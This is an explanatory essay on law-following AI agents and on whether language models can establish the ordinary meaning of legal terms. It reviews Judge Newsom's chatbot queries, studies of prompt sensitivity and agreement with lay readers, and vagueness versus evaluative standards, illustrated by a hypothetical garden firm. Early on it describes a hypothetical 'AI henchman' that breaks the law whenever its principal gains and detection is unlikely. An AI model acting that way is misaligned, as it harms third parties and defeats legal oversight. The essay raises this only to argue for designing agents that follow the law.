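# Word Meaning and Value Judgment When AI Agents Follow the Law

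## Background: how an AI agent comes to face questions of legal meaning

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out computer tasks on its own, such as searching the web, answering messages, placing orders and filing forms. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text. Because an agent can act, it can also break the law. It may defraud a customer or break into another firm's computers, either because its user told it to or because the unlawful route was the shortest way to a lawful goal. Lawyers and computer scientists have therefore begun to ask how to build agents that stay within the law. Part of the answer depends on the much older problem of how to work out what a legal text requires.

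### The proposal for law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. Such an agent is loyal to its principal, the person or body it works for, but only within the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but weighs a legal prohibition only by how breaking it would affect its principal. A henchman would still obey a good deal of law, since a fine or a lawsuit hurts its principal, but it would break the law when its principal stands to gain and will probably get away with it. They warn that loyalty alone does not produce law-following behaviour and that developers have to design for it.

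Their claim is narrower than the name suggests. They rank the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law well above niche rules, do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, and are open to letting an agent run some legal risk. They think the case is strongest where agents exercise government power and say they are unsure about other settings. They therefore take no firm position on an agent that looks after the contracts and web pages of a small private firm, though such an agent would have to read legal texts in much the same way.

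A small literature on law-following AI has since developed. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) record a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge. They use "law-following AI" for a type of system, for the policy of requiring such systems in some settings, and for the field that studies both. Here it means the type of system. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, place it within a broader programme that also uses methods of legal interpretation to guide how AI systems reason, and uses legal concepts as models for making them trustworthy.

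### Why the agent must do its own legal reasoning

Much of the earlier scholarship on machines that obey the law assumed that programmers would translate a small number of legal commands into code before switching the machine on. That is feasible for a speed limit but much less so for a statute written in general language, so many scholars doubted the whole project. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have removed this obstacle because they can work from the text of the statute itself. An agent built on a language model could look up the applicable law, reason about it, keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

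Before it acts, a law-following agent has to decide whether it must refuse an order or whether a step it is considering runs too great a risk of illegality. These questions can come up partway through almost any commercial task. If the agent had to wait for a lawyer's opinion on each one, it would lose most of the speed that makes it worth having. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that their proposal would be far less attractive if obeying the law unavoidably made agents much less efficient. They expect lawyers to keep handling some questions, but the agent must recognise which ones to pass on and resolve the rest itself.

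Whether models reason about law well enough is an empirical question, and their scores have risen quickly. O'Keefe and colleagues cite results from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, on which GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, while models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. They argue from the rate of improvement and do not claim that those scores were good enough. Lawfare reports that GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the same benchmark, and that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 had earned no better than a B in 2022.

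These gains are real but should be interpreted with care. The workshop participants pointed out that law differs between jurisdictions, so a score on one body of law may not carry over to another, and that the quality of a memo or brief is partly a matter of taste. Law exams also give credit for arguing a doubtful point well, whereas an agent has to act on one answer. An average over many tasks is also a poor guide to which kinds of legal question a model handles well.

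### Ordinary meaning and a sense of usage

Many legal questions are, at least on their face, questions about words. American courts presume that the terms of a statute have their ordinary meaning unless the context indicates otherwise, and Basile (2024) counts this presumption among the two most fundamental doctrines of statutory interpretation. Ordinary meaning is the sense an ordinary speaker would give the text. It rests on linguistic intuition, a competent speaker's untutored sense of whether a word applies to a case. For example, most English speakers know at once that a wheelbarrow is not furniture, though few could state the rule they are following.

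The presumption is not straightforward. Mouritsen observes in *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation* that US courts often use the term "ordinary meaning" but have no shared and coherent understanding of it. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (2023), which reports five studies with 4,365 participants in all, also found that lay readers pay attention to a text's genre and regularly take words in a legal text in a technical sense. If so, an ordinary speaker can understand the same word differently in a statute than in a conversation.

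A language model might have something like a speaker's intuition because of how developers train it. They split a huge body of text into words or pieces of words, show the model a stretch of it, and have the model assign a probability to every unit that could come next. If the model gave the actual next unit a low probability, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to raise it. Over trillions of units, the weights come to reflect which words tend to appear together. "Landscaping" often appears near turf, shrubs and retaining walls, in contractors' advertisements and in quarrels between neighbours, but hardly ever near dentistry. Developers then train the model further, on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing a text. This training is a reason to expect the model to have a sense of how words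 are used, but it does not prove that it does. The training text mixes everyday writing with statutes, judgments and dictionaries, and the later training can pull the model's answers away from the usage it learned earlier.

### Rules, standards and doctrine

Knowing how people use words helps a reader apply some laws more than others. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, fixes in advance what is required. A standard, such as a duty to drive reasonably, leaves that to be judged in each case. Both use common English words, but a driver who understands "drive reasonably" may still wonder whether 40 miles per hour is too fast on a wet road at dusk.

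Courts decide such cases with the help of doctrine, the body of tests, factors and precedents that they build up over time and that gives a legal term its content. A lawyer who wants to know what a standard demands will usually look there before consulting a dictionary. Lawfare describes tests of reasonableness as pervasive in the law, which means that an agent able to apply only speed limits and definitions could not handle much of ordinary business. Kolt and colleagues state that AI systems cannot yet effectively make the complex normative judgments that reasoning from past cases requires, though they expect this to change.

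### Interpretation and construction

Legal theory distinguishes interpretation from construction. *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction* (Solum, 2010) defines interpretation as discovering the linguistic meaning of a legal text, and construction as giving the text legal effect, either by turning it into doctrine or by applying it to a case. Its main illustration is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids Congress to make laws abridging the freedom of speech. American courts have developed doctrine under it on billboards, on orders that stop a publication in advance, and on limits to the time, place and manner of speech. The courts' reasons for this doctrine may have been excellent, but they did not come from the linguistic meaning of the clause, which does not mention such things as billboards.

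Solum holds that linguistic meaning is a fact about the world that depends on how people use words and on the regularities of grammar. It would therefore be a category mistake to argue that a sentence means something because it would be morally better if it did. Morality can still serve as indirect evidence, but only of what the speaker probably meant. When someone says "I would kill for some ice cream", the wrongness of killing helps a listener conclude that the speaker is exaggerating. In construction, however, defending a doctrine requires an appeal to norms, such as respect for precedent, deference to the legislature or some principle of political morality. A normative theory of construction can still constrain judges, for example by telling them to defer to elected officials whenever the text is unclear.

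The difference between ambiguity and vagueness shows where interpretation ends and construction begins. A word is ambiguous if it has more than one sense, as "cool" can describe a room or a trumpeter, and context usually settles which sense is meant. A word is vague if it has borderline cases. A man of six foot four is tall and a man of five foot two is not, but English usage doesn't settle whether a man of five foot eleven is. Interpretation can show that "tall" is vague, but a court that has to draw a line must do so by construction. Some texts need more construction than others. The constitutional provision for two senators from each state can be applied so directly that construction goes unnoticed, while "due process of law" needs a great deal of it.

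An English case from 1951, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language*, shows the two activities occurring together. Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle without pneumatic tyres on a road. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and towed it down the road behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was one for the purposes of the Act, whose aims included protecting road surfaces. Everyone involved was competent in English, and on the encyclopedia's account they disagreed about how to reconcile two legal principles: that criminal liability needs unequivocal words, and that courts should pursue the purposes for which Parliament legislated.

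The designers of a law-following agent would face the same choice. Kolt and colleagues list the method of interpretation among the decisions someone has to make for such a system. The options include textualism (keeping close to the words) and purposivism (reading the words in light of the law's aims). An agent advising Burr might have approved the iron wheels under one method and objected to them under the other, even with the same command of English.

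Solum writes mainly about courts but also recognises "private construction", in which private persons give effect to statutes and contracts without a judge. An agent that reads a contract and then acts on its reading does something very similar. The distinction between interpretation and construction has critics. In *A Critical Examination of the Distinction between Interpretation and Construction*, Schauer doubts that anyone can even interpret technical or evaluative legal language without drawing on legal values.

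### A hypothetical garden firm

The discussion from here on uses a hypothetical AI agent that manages an online garden-services firm in the United States. The agent takes bookings, orders supplies, pays invoices and maintains the website, and its developers have designed it to follow the law. In one week it faces four questions.

- A customer wants a trampoline sunk into the lawn. The firm promises customers that insurance covers all its work, and its policy covers "landscaping". Is this job landscaping? (The question echoes *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a federal appeal of 2024.)
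- A supplier delivered turf nineteen days after the order. The parties had agreed no date, so the law allowed the supplier "a reasonable time". Was the delivery late, and may the firm complain?
- Under a long-running supply contract, the same supplier has sent out a price list with a misplaced decimal point. May the agent order a season's paving at a tenth of the price before anyone notices, consistently with the firm's duty of "good faith"?
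- Customers join the firm's lawn-care plan with one click and leave it through five screens, on each of which the button for staying is the larger. Is the cancellation page "unfair or deceptive", in the words of the federal consumer protection statute?

The agent has to answer the legal question before it acts, when no court has ruled on its case. Its designers have to choose beforehand whether it should predict what a court would decide or reach its own view of the law.

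All four questions ask whether a quoted phrase fits some facts, but they do not all call for the same evidence. The landscaping question is a word-meaning question, so evidence of how people ordinarily use the word bears on it directly. "A reasonable time" and "good faith" are evaluative standards, and applying them requires judging whether conduct is good enough, fair enough or justified. A fluent speaker knows what "a reasonable time" means but may not know whether nineteen days was reasonable for turf in April. To find out, the speaker would have to learn how quickly turf spoils, what the trade expects, what the parties knew and how courts have treated similar delays, and then decide whether the supplier did well enough. Applying "unfair or deceptive" also requires more than knowledge of English, though the two adjectives may require different things.

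## Word-meaning questions and what a sense of usage can show

A language model's sense of English usage should help more with the trampoline question than with the garden agent's other three. The insurance policy covers "landscaping", and the agent's model has learned from far more writing about lawns and patios than any judge will ever read. The agent's simplest option is to ask itself, or another model, and act on the answer. A federal judge has tried something similar, and several groups of researchers have tested how well it works.

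### The argument for asking a model

The case for relying on the answer has four steps:

1. Courts that look for ordinary meaning want to know how ordinary speakers use a word.
2. How speakers use a word is a fact, and evidence can establish it.
3. Developers train language models on an enormous quantity of what people have written.
4. A model's answers about a word therefore reflect how people use it, which makes them evidence of the fact the court is after.

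Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that the vast majority of textualist judges and scholars regard the study of ordinary meaning as partly empirical. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in oral argument that polling a hundred ordinary English speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle questions of ordinary meaning.

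Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, think evidence of ordinary meaning matters to lawyers who are not textualists too. They imagine a town that bans vehicles from its park and an official who must decide whether the ban covers bicycles. The official has an excellent study of how the town's residents understand the word, but some pages are missing, so the official cannot tell whether 99 percent or 1 percent of residents count a bicycle as a vehicle. It is hard to think of a theory of interpretation under which the missing pages would not be worth looking for.

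Courts rarely have such a study. Judges mostly rely on intuition, dictionaries and hypothetical examples, and only occasionally on a survey or a corpus (a large searchable collection of texts). A language model might be a cheap substitute for the poll Roberts had in mind. The simplest way to use one is to ask a chatbot what a term in a legal text ordinarily means, which Waldon and colleagues call a "direct query."

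### Judge Newsom's two concurrences

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, queried language models directly in two cases in 2024. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a child was hurt on an in-ground trampoline that a contractor had installed in a family's back yard, and the contractor's insurer refused to defend the contractor in the lawsuit that followed. The parties argued over whether the job was "landscaping". The court ruled for the insurer without answering that question, because the contractor had said in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment.

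Newsom agreed with the result and wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion with no binding force, on the question the court had left open. He had asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" It defined the word broadly, roughly as changing the visible features of a piece of land for aesthetic or practical purposes. He then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT answered that it could be.

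He took the answer seriously because of the training data, which he understood to range from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. He thought this range meant models can offer "useful statistical predictions about how, in the main, ordinary people ordinarily use words".

*United States v. Deleon* concerned a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. The federal sentencing guidelines prescribe a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and the court held that its precedents settled that this robber had. In another concurrence, Newsom asked three chatbots, ten times each, for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained," a phrase that dictionaries do not define as a unit. The thirty answers differed in wording but shared a core meaning, which was limiting a person's movement by bodily force or by a physical device or barrier. That description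 fits a robber who ties up a cashier better than one who only threatens to shoot.

Newsom made modest claims about using language models to interpret words. In *Snell* he said he had moved from thinking the idea ludicrous to "a pretty firm 'maybe'", and he presented models as one tool among several. In *Deleon* he thought they might play an auxiliary role alongside dictionaries. He did not propose that a chatbot's answer should decide a case, and no chatbot's answer decided either of these cases.

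The method has weaknesses that his two trials could not reveal. A definition does not settle whether the word fits a particular case. A contractor who lays a car park is landscaping by ChatGPT's definition, since the work changes the visible features of land for a practical purpose, but few people would use the word that way. Asking the same question ten times shows only how much the answer varies by chance when the wording stays fixed. The answer might still change if the opposing lawyer phrased the question differently.

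Agreement among three chatbots about what a word means is weaker confirmation than agreement among three strangers, because many leading models may learn from overlapping collections of web text. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) notes this possible overlap, though its experiment concerns what is reasonable rather than word meaning.

### Checking a model against a survey

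Engel and McAdams tested whether a model's answers match people's. Their benchmark was a survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, who had asked more than 2,800 English speakers whether objects such as a bus, a bicycle or a skateboard are vehicles. They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo and ran every prompt 100 times.

They chose this model over the newer GPT-4 because they wanted a distribution of replies and not only the model's single best one. That is legally sound, because if speakers are split over whether a skateboard is a vehicle, a court should know that, and one confident reply would conceal it. But repeated runs of one model may not vary as people's answers do. The model might answer "yes" every time about an object that divides real speakers seventy to thirty. The survey was therefore essential to check whether the two distributions match.

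Engel and McAdams tried four ways of asking. They repeated the survey question directly, had the model reason step by step before replying, and used two versions of what they call a belief prompt, one answered with a percentage and the other on a Likert scale, a graded scale common in questionnaires. Some prompts failed. The belief prompt with the Likert scale worked best, so they used it for questions that would be expensive to study by survey. They told the model that "vehicle" appeared in a ban on vehicles in a park, then in other rules (five in all), and then that the rule had one of six purposes. They also asked about the word's meaning in the 1950s.

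They conclude that, with the right prompting, GPT provides useful data on ordinary meaning very cheaply and can at least be combined with other methods. They also warn that the wrong methods produce "a form of junk science".

The warning applies to Newsom's queries, since the result depended on the form of the question and he had no benchmark for choosing the form. It also limits what Engel and McAdams can claim. They chose the best prompt by comparing its results with people's answers about "vehicle", and that prompt may fit less well on "landscaping". "Vehicle" is also an unusual test word, because "No vehicles in the park" is the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's classic example, and lawyers have argued in print about bicycles and skateboards ever since. A model could have learned a good deal about vehicles from those arguments without learning anything comparable about trampolines.

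### Weak points in the argument

The argument assumes that the court wants to know how ordinary speakers use the word, but courts often have a different question or an additional one. In *Snell* another part of the contract decided the claim, and in *Deleon* precedent did, so a perfect account of English usage would have changed neither result. Statutes and contracts also define many of their own terms. And because lay readers often take words in legal texts in a technical sense, someone who asks about "landscaping" without including the policy may be asking about the wrong use of the word.

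How people use a word seems to be a matter of fact, but the fact may be that speakers disagree. Someone then has to decide how large a share of speakers is enough to establish a meaning. Facts about usage don't determine that share. A later section discusses whether values enter word-meaning questions at this point and others.

Newsom relied most heavily on the claim about training data, which Waldon and colleagues reject. They list four myths: that training data reflects natural language use, that developers optimise chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language, that chatbots can accurately generalise about their own training data, and that chatbots are less biased than traditional interpretive tools. Trampolines illustrate the first myth, since people mostly talk about them aloud, in gardens and shops, and little of that talk reaches a training set. The text that does reach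 it was written for some purpose, such as selling trampolines or insuring against them.

Even a model trained on perfect data could use a word as people do and still misreport how they use it. A model that has learned how people use "landscaping" will tend to use it where they would. But when someone asks what the word means, the model has to make a statement about language, and its training text already contains many such statements, in dictionaries, textbooks and online arguments about grammar. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, think it likely that models imitate or summarise this material. If so, the answer draws mainly on what people say about words and only indirectly on how they use them, and a judge could mistake a paraphrased dictionary definition for a survey of millions of sentences.

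This objection is serious but not decisive. As Purushothama and colleagues concede, a model that accurately summarised ordinary people's opinions about meaning could still be a reliable and cheap tool. People are not especially good at explaining their own usage either, but researchers still survey them. In practice, a model's usefulness depends on whether its answers agree with people's over a wide range of cases and stay the same when only the form of the question changes.

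### A test on 138 insurance disputes

Purushothama and colleagues tested whether language models' answers stay the same when a question is reworded and whether they agree with lay readers' answers, in what they describe as the most extensive experimental evaluation of language models for legal interpretation to date. They treat both as necessary conditions, so a model that fails either should not be used for ordinary-meaning analysis, though one that passes both might still be unsuitable for other reasons.

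The material came from an earlier experiment, in which Waldon and others showed native English speakers in the United States short disputes based on real insurance policies. In one of the 138 scenarios, Steve's car insurance covers damage to car accessories while they are in or on the car, and a minor accident damages his GPS navigation system. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide" when asked whether the insurance covered the loss. The data contain 4,140 judgments, about thirty for each scenario, and the majority favoured coverage in 84 of the 138.

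The researchers put the same scenarios to fifteen models. Fourteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and GPT-2 families. These had up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The fifteenth was GPT-4, which OpenAI runs on its own servers. Some of the fifteen were base models, which had only the first stage of training, and others were instruction-tuned, meaning they were also trained to answer questions. None was a "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers.

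Each question told the model to consider only how the key word "would be understood by ordinary speakers of English". The researchers worded the rest of the question in nine ways. They asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no" and then "no or yes", and whether he was not covered. They also asked whether the model agreed, or disagreed, with the statement that he was covered, and with the statement that he was not. Other versions offered the two outcomes as options A and B, in both orders. The facts and the policy stayed the same, so a reader with a settled view should reach the same outcome all nine times.

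Each reply's score, Δ, is the total probability the model gave to first words meaning "covered" minus the total it gave to first words meaning "not covered". Δ runs from −1 to +1. If a model mirrored people perfectly, the share of people who answered "covered" would equal 0.5Δ + 0.5, so a model with no preference (Δ = 0) would correspond to an even split.

Models rarely gave the same outcome across all nine wordings of a question. *Not ready for the bench* (2025), the first version of the paper, tested fifteen models on 138 scenarios, and in 2,061 of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs the model gave both outcomes at least once. When the question changed from "do you agree that he is covered" to "do you agree that he is not covered", the rate at which the 70-billion-parameter Llama found coverage changed by 64 percentage points in the base model and 46 in the instruction-tuned one. Six of the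 fifteen models, which the paper compares to stopped clocks, gave the same answer to the plain yes-or-no question in at least 127 of the 138 scenarios.

The table shows a selection of the instruction-tuned models and GPT-4. R² is the share of the variation in people's answers across scenarios that a straight-line prediction from the model's scores accounts for; 1 would be a perfect fit. R² and the last column both use the wording that suited each model best.

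| Model | Scenarios (of 138) where at least 8 of 9 wordings gave the same outcome | Best R² with people's answers | Match with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 2 | 0.52 | 79% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 19 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 34 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 19 | 0.06 | 60% |
| Always answering "covered" | – | – | 61% |

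The headline figure of 2,061 out of 2,070 makes GPT-4 look worse than it was, because at least seven of its nine answers agreed in 125 of the 138 scenarios. A defender could add that no judge would ask a chatbot whether it disagrees with the statement that someone is not covered, and models were already known to handle negation badly. Four of the nine wordings, three of which used disagreement or negation, accounted for about two thirds of the minority answers. But dropping those four does not make the models consistent as a group, because the other five wordings produced a unanimous answer in only about a third of cases.

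Steadiness alone also shows little. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was steadier than the larger Llama, but it answered "not covered" to the plain yes-or-no question in every scenario.

Agreement with people rose with model size and instruction tuning, and only the two largest instruction-tuned systems had an R² above 0.5 on any wording. GPT-4's 83 percent is generous because the researchers used the human answers to help set the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered", which a judge or an agent could not do for a new case. GPT-4 also made some confident errors. On one scenario its Δ was 0.85, which under the formula predicts that about 92 percent of people would find coverage, but only 17 percent did.

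However, 83 percent is hard to judge without knowing how often a single person would agree with the majority. In a scenario that splits people sixty to forty, a randomly chosen participant sides with the majority only 60 percent of the time, and that would not show that the participant doesn't understand English. Participants could also answer "can't decide", whereas the models had to choose.

The latest version keeps the scenarios, models and wordings of the first and mainly changes the argument. The 2025 title described language models as not ready for the bench. The 2026 paper argues against the specific assumption behind Newsom's opinions, that training on a vast amount of text is enough by itself to make a model a good guide to ordinary usage. It allows that newer or purpose-built systems could do better, if rigorous tests confirm it. This narrower conclusion fits the evidence better,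 because most of the models were small and several had no training in answering questions.

### The dispute over a standard of correctness

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein raise two objections that Purushothama and colleagues tried to quantify. The first is a reliability gap, meaning that models do not always give consistent and reproducible answers. The second is an epistemic gap, meaning that nobody has shown that what a model writes about a term accurately measures what ordinary people understand by it. Better engineering might close the reliability gap without narrowing the epistemic gap, since a model can be consistently wrong. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein go further in a passage their opponents quote, arguing that no experiment could show a generative method to be correct because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for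 legal meaning".

The opponents, Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, proposed in 2024 that courts use language models to interpret contracts. At that stage they defended the idea partly on practical grounds, arguing that a model need not be perfect if its results are more consistent and more affordable than what litigants get now. Jonathan Choi then generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of their five test questions and found the answers highly sensitive to phrasing, which undercut the claim of consistency.

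Arbel and Hoffman (2026) respond to the demand for ground truth with an experiment in *Generative Gap Filling*. They took real signed contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the document. They could then check each answer against what the parties had written. Lay readers recovered the hidden term about half the time, twice the rate of chance, and law students did barely better. Experienced lawyers were right 59 percent of the time and the language models 88 percent. Arbel and Hoffman report that differently trained models consistently gave the same answer under various prompts, and that the models also predicted correctly on more than a hundred other contracts.

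They also tested whether the models' predictions depended on the contract's text or only on what contracts usually contain. When they rewrote a contract to favour the other side, the predictions shifted to match, and when they withheld the text, accuracy fell. They estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals are structured and one third from the contract's own language. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right about 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual.

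This refutes the claim that no experiment can grade a generative method, at least for what a particular pair of parties agreed. It does not show that models can identify the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", because the hidden terms record what two parties chose. A model can predict that choice from commercial habit without being especially good at judging how the public uses words.

Ordinary meaning can be judged by a different standard, the answers of ordinary speakers. Engel and McAdams used this standard, as did Purushothama and colleagues. The objection by Grimmelmann and his co-authors is therefore weakest on pure questions of usage and stronger where "legal meaning" includes more than usage.

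A second defence compares models with judges instead of with perfection. In *Traditional and Computational Canons* (2025), Eric Martínez asked judges, lawyers, lay people and language models about disputes over ordinary meaning from decided American cases. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78 percent of items in his study, and on 83 percent of those where lay people had a clear majority view. Martínez concluded that models can track the lay consensus at least as well as courts do.

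Purushothama and colleagues do not dispute the numbers, which are close to their own. They answer that a judge should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and does not reliably indicate when it is wrong.

Both sides have a point, and they are answering different questions. A source that is right four times in five may well be better than one judge's hunch. But a judge's errors affect only that judge's cases, while a popular model would repeat the same error for everyone who uses it, including every firm whose agent runs on it.

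### What the newer models change

Most of this evidence comes from older models. Engel and McAdams used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Newsom's queries date from 2024, and the most capable system in the insurance study was GPT-4. These systems all predate the models of 2026, so their scores do not measure how well an agent that a firm would deploy now would perform. Purushothama and colleagues noted that their results might understate what models with reasoning or search could do.

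Dawson Petersen, Abhishek Purushothama and Nathan Schneider come closest to testing current models in a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026). They collected new human judgments on materials based on the same insurance scenarios and tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on those materials with and without its reasoning mode. According to the summary in the latest version of the insurance study, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to rewording, but its agreement with people was still lacking.

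One would expect this pattern if the two gaps are separate. A model that reasons before it answers can work out that "not covered: no" and "covered: yes" mean the same thing, so it stops contradicting itself. But working through the logic of a question does not show how other people use a word. Reasoning might even make the model worse at judging this, because it may end up reading an insurance policy as a lawyer would.

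The same concern applies to rising scores on law exams. Purushothama and colleagues observe that a model specialised in law would be the wrong tool for studying ordinary meaning, which is about how the general public understands words.

The critical studies also come from overlapping teams. Brandon Waldon and Nathan Schneider worked on both the article against direct queries and the insurance study, and Purushothama and Schneider worked on the follow-up. It is therefore reassuring that Martínez, who used different data and draws the opposite conclusion, reports similar figures for GPT-4. The finding that GPT-5 diverges from people does not yet have the same independent support.

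### When a model's answer is good evidence

The legal question must depend on ordinary usage to begin with. For the trampoline, checking this means reading the rest of the policy, including the application form, for a definition or an exclusion, and finding out whether a court has already interpreted the term. The contractor in *Snell* lost because of a statement about playground equipment in his application. If none of this settles the matter, the query should include the relevant clause and describe the job, because "Is this landscaping?" may get a different answer when the word appears in an insurance policy than when it appears in a gardening magazine.

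It is better to ask the model how ordinary speakers would classify this particular job, and how divided they would be, than to ask for a definition and apply it. The model should be able to answer that speakers would disagree or that it cannot tell. Whoever runs the query should fix the wordings in advance, include reversed and negated versions, and keep all the answers. Otherwise an interested party can rephrase the question until the desired answer appears, which Waldon and colleagues call "prompt shopping". Their experiments with adversarial prompts on the two Newsom questions showed that very slight, possibly unintended changes can reverse a chatbot's answer. An agent that works for the garden firm is an interested party because the firm earns money if the answer is yes.

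A model that answers consistently also needs a record of agreement with people. The best record would come from surveys on many terms of the same general kind, carried out after the model's training ended so that it cannot have learned the results, and kept separate from the data used to choose the prompt. The record should also show whether the model's confidence matches survey results. If the model estimates that 90 percent of speakers would call something landscaping, the survey figure should usually be near 90 percent. Such a record would expose errors like GPT-4's mistake about the scenario that only 17 percent of people thought was covered. It would apply to only one version of one model, so a new release would need a new test. Waldon and colleagues recommend open models and documented settings, partly so that others can repeat the query.

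Other evidence should be able to contradict the model's answer. Waldon and colleagues accept that a model can be useful to an interpreter as a "dialectical" partner that suggests arguments and examples the interpreter has overlooked. A model used this way might produce the claim that garden designers advertise sunken trampolines alongside ponds and decking, or that trampoline installers run a separate trade. Anyone can check such claims against advertisements, a corpus or a survey. Confirmed claims would be good evidence about "landscaping" even if the model had no reliable sense of usage.

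## What makes a legal standard evaluative

Advertisements, a corpus or a survey could all help to settle whether a sunken trampoline is "landscaping". None of them would help much to settle whether turf that arrived nineteen days after the order came within "a reasonable time". The firm and its supplier both know what that phrase means, and they could still disagree about whether nineteen days was reasonable. Many legal words are vague or general but can be applied without judging whether conduct was good enough, so neither vagueness nor generality explains how "a reasonable time" differs from "landscaping".

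### Vague, general and open-textured words

Suppose a town forbids leaf blowers "at night". "Night" is vague in the same way as "tall". For a while after sunset, a competent speaker can know exactly how dark it is and still not know whether to call it night. This uncertainty does not involve values. A neighbour who hates leaf blowers has no better reason than the gardener to call 8.40 p.m. night, and once they agree on how dark it is, they have no more facts to discover. The town could remove the uncertainty by specifying an hour.

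Vagueness alone can leave a law-following agent without an answer. *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott 1997) argues that vague wording makes some legal requirements indeterminate, though not all, and that vagueness cannot be eliminated from law. Endicott adds, more tentatively, that the indeterminate cases are not trivial or marginal. If he is right, complete knowledge of English usage would still leave some cases unresolved, even under laws that contain no evaluative word.

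People also call a statement "vague" when it is too general. Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, recalls telling a benefits officer at his job that he had two children, both over 21. The officer replied that this was too vague, because an employee's children could in some circumstances stay eligible until their 26th birthday. "Over 21" has a sharp boundary, but it covered too wide a range of ages for the officer's purpose. Soames treats this as one of two kinds of vagueness, but it causes a different problem from "night", and "generality" is a clearer name for it. The legal word "minor", where a statute defines it as a person under eighteen, is general in this way. It covers both a newborn and a seventeen-year-old who wants to order a pond, but anyone who knows a customer's date of birth can tell whether the word applies.

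"Mother" has a different weakness. Until the late twentieth century, the woman whose egg a child grew from was always the woman who gave birth to it, so a statute about mothers did not need to distinguish the two roles. In vitro fertilisation made it possible for two different women to fill them. The word had seemed definite, but past usage did not settle this unforeseen case. Philosophers call the possibility of such cases open texture, a term from Friedrich Waismann, whose main example was gold. In a passage that Zeifert quotes in *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann says that we define gold by contrast with some other metals, which is enough for present needs, and overlook the other directions in which we have not defined it. If a metal passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation, the definition would not settle whether to call it gold.

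Waismann saw open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness. Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's Open Texture*, considers this a mistake, and also objects to Waismann's view that a word is vague when its use fluctuates. The legal literature has further blurred the distinction between open texture and vagueness. Hart (1961) brought open texture into legal theory in "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism", a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. He applied the term both to things nobody had thought of and to familiar borderline objects, such as roller skates under a ban on vehicles. A lawyer who calls a statute open-textured may therefore mean only that it is vague.

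More importantly, Hart explained why better drafting cannot prevent such cases. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts. Their aims are therefore partly unsettled, because they have never weighed them against interests that arise only in unforeseen cases. Someone must then choose, and the choice may well involve values, but that does not make the word itself evaluative. For example, a legislature that used the word "mother" before in vitro fertilisation was not asking courts to decide which of two women would be the better mother.

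### Words that evaluate

Courts do face a question of that sort in family law. When separated parents cannot agree where a child should live, courts commonly decide by "the best interests of the child". If only two homes are available, the judge has to rank them and needs no cut-off point on a scale, so vagueness causes little of the difficulty. Two judges with the same evidence and the same command of English may still disagree because one cares most about a settled school and the other gives more weight to living near grandparents. Each can offer the other reasons, whereas the neighbours arguing about "night" had none left to offer once they agreed about the light.

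"A reasonable time" is vague, general and evaluative, so people easily confuse these features. A turf buyer may be sure that nineteen days is a disgraceful delivery time, while a grower is equally sure that it is good after a wet spring. If the phrase were only vague, disagreement would cluster in doubtful cases, and people would hesitate over them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats evaluative language and vague language in law as separate problems.

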